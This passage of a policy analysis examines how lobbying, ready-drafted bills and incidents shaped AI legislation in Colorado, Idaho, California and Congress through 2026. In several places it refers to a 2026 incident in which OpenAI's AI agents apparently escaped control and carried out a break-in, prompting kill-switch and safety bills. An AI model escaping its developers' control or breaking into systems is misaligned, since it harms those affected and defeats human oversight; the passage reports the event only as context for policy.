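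Lobbying may have helped divide the parties in Colorado. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after ten insurance associations opposed it or sought major changes. The next year, a facial recognition bill won some Republican votes, with six academics supporting it and only two witnesses opposing it. But the insurance debate was largely about racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, so the lobbying may have made little difference. The survey and case studies cover AI in general and do not directly address catastrophic risk.

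### Why it helps to have a bill ready

An incident gives lawmakers a reason to act but little time to write a law, so groups that already have a draft can use the opportunity while others are still deciding what to ask for. Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial is a small example. A civil liberties campaigner told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in health benefits, which interested some who had opposed the bill. The trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft the bill. The legislature passed it unanimously. The lawsuit, the campaigner and the trade association all contributed, and nobody could say which mattered most.

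Hawley and Blumenthal also had a bill ready in September 2026. In their letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Solender reported that the insiders' warnings had also revived interest in the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act. Sanders instead organized a closed Senate briefing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) lists Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in, among the announced speakers.

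In California, Newsom signed two bills on independent assessments and AI auditors soon after the incident. Legislators had introduced both in 2025. But LaCasse points out that neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down, which is the most obvious lesson of an escape. Legislators passed bills on assessment because those were the texts available to them. They might have passed them without the incident, because California's legislative session ends at about the same time every year.

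The Senate talks show how quickly an opportunity can pass. Around 10 September, people close to Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune thought the senators' bill might appear within a week and was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterms. But the senators had no agreed text, and the talks stalled within three weeks. Subramanyam had a bill to amend, the FRONTIER Act, but it didn't get the September committee vote he wanted. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) had found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it.

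Crises have led to large bipartisan laws before. Solender cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. President Biden supported all three, whereas Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax. This contrast fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the president's position matters more than lobbying money.

Events also change what lobbyists ask for. Weeks after its agents caused the incident, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, and Chris Lehane wrote that the company would support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, or decided that some law was coming and it should help write it. Either way, a senator who followed OpenAI's advice in September would have been responding to both the event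 and the lobbying.

The break-in will be almost six months old when the new Congress meets on 3 January, and it will have to compete with newer events for lawmakers' attention. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) group the inquiries that lawmakers have promised under ten headings, one of which is AI companies and policy. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Such investigations will need some of the same staff and hearing time as frontier AI bills.
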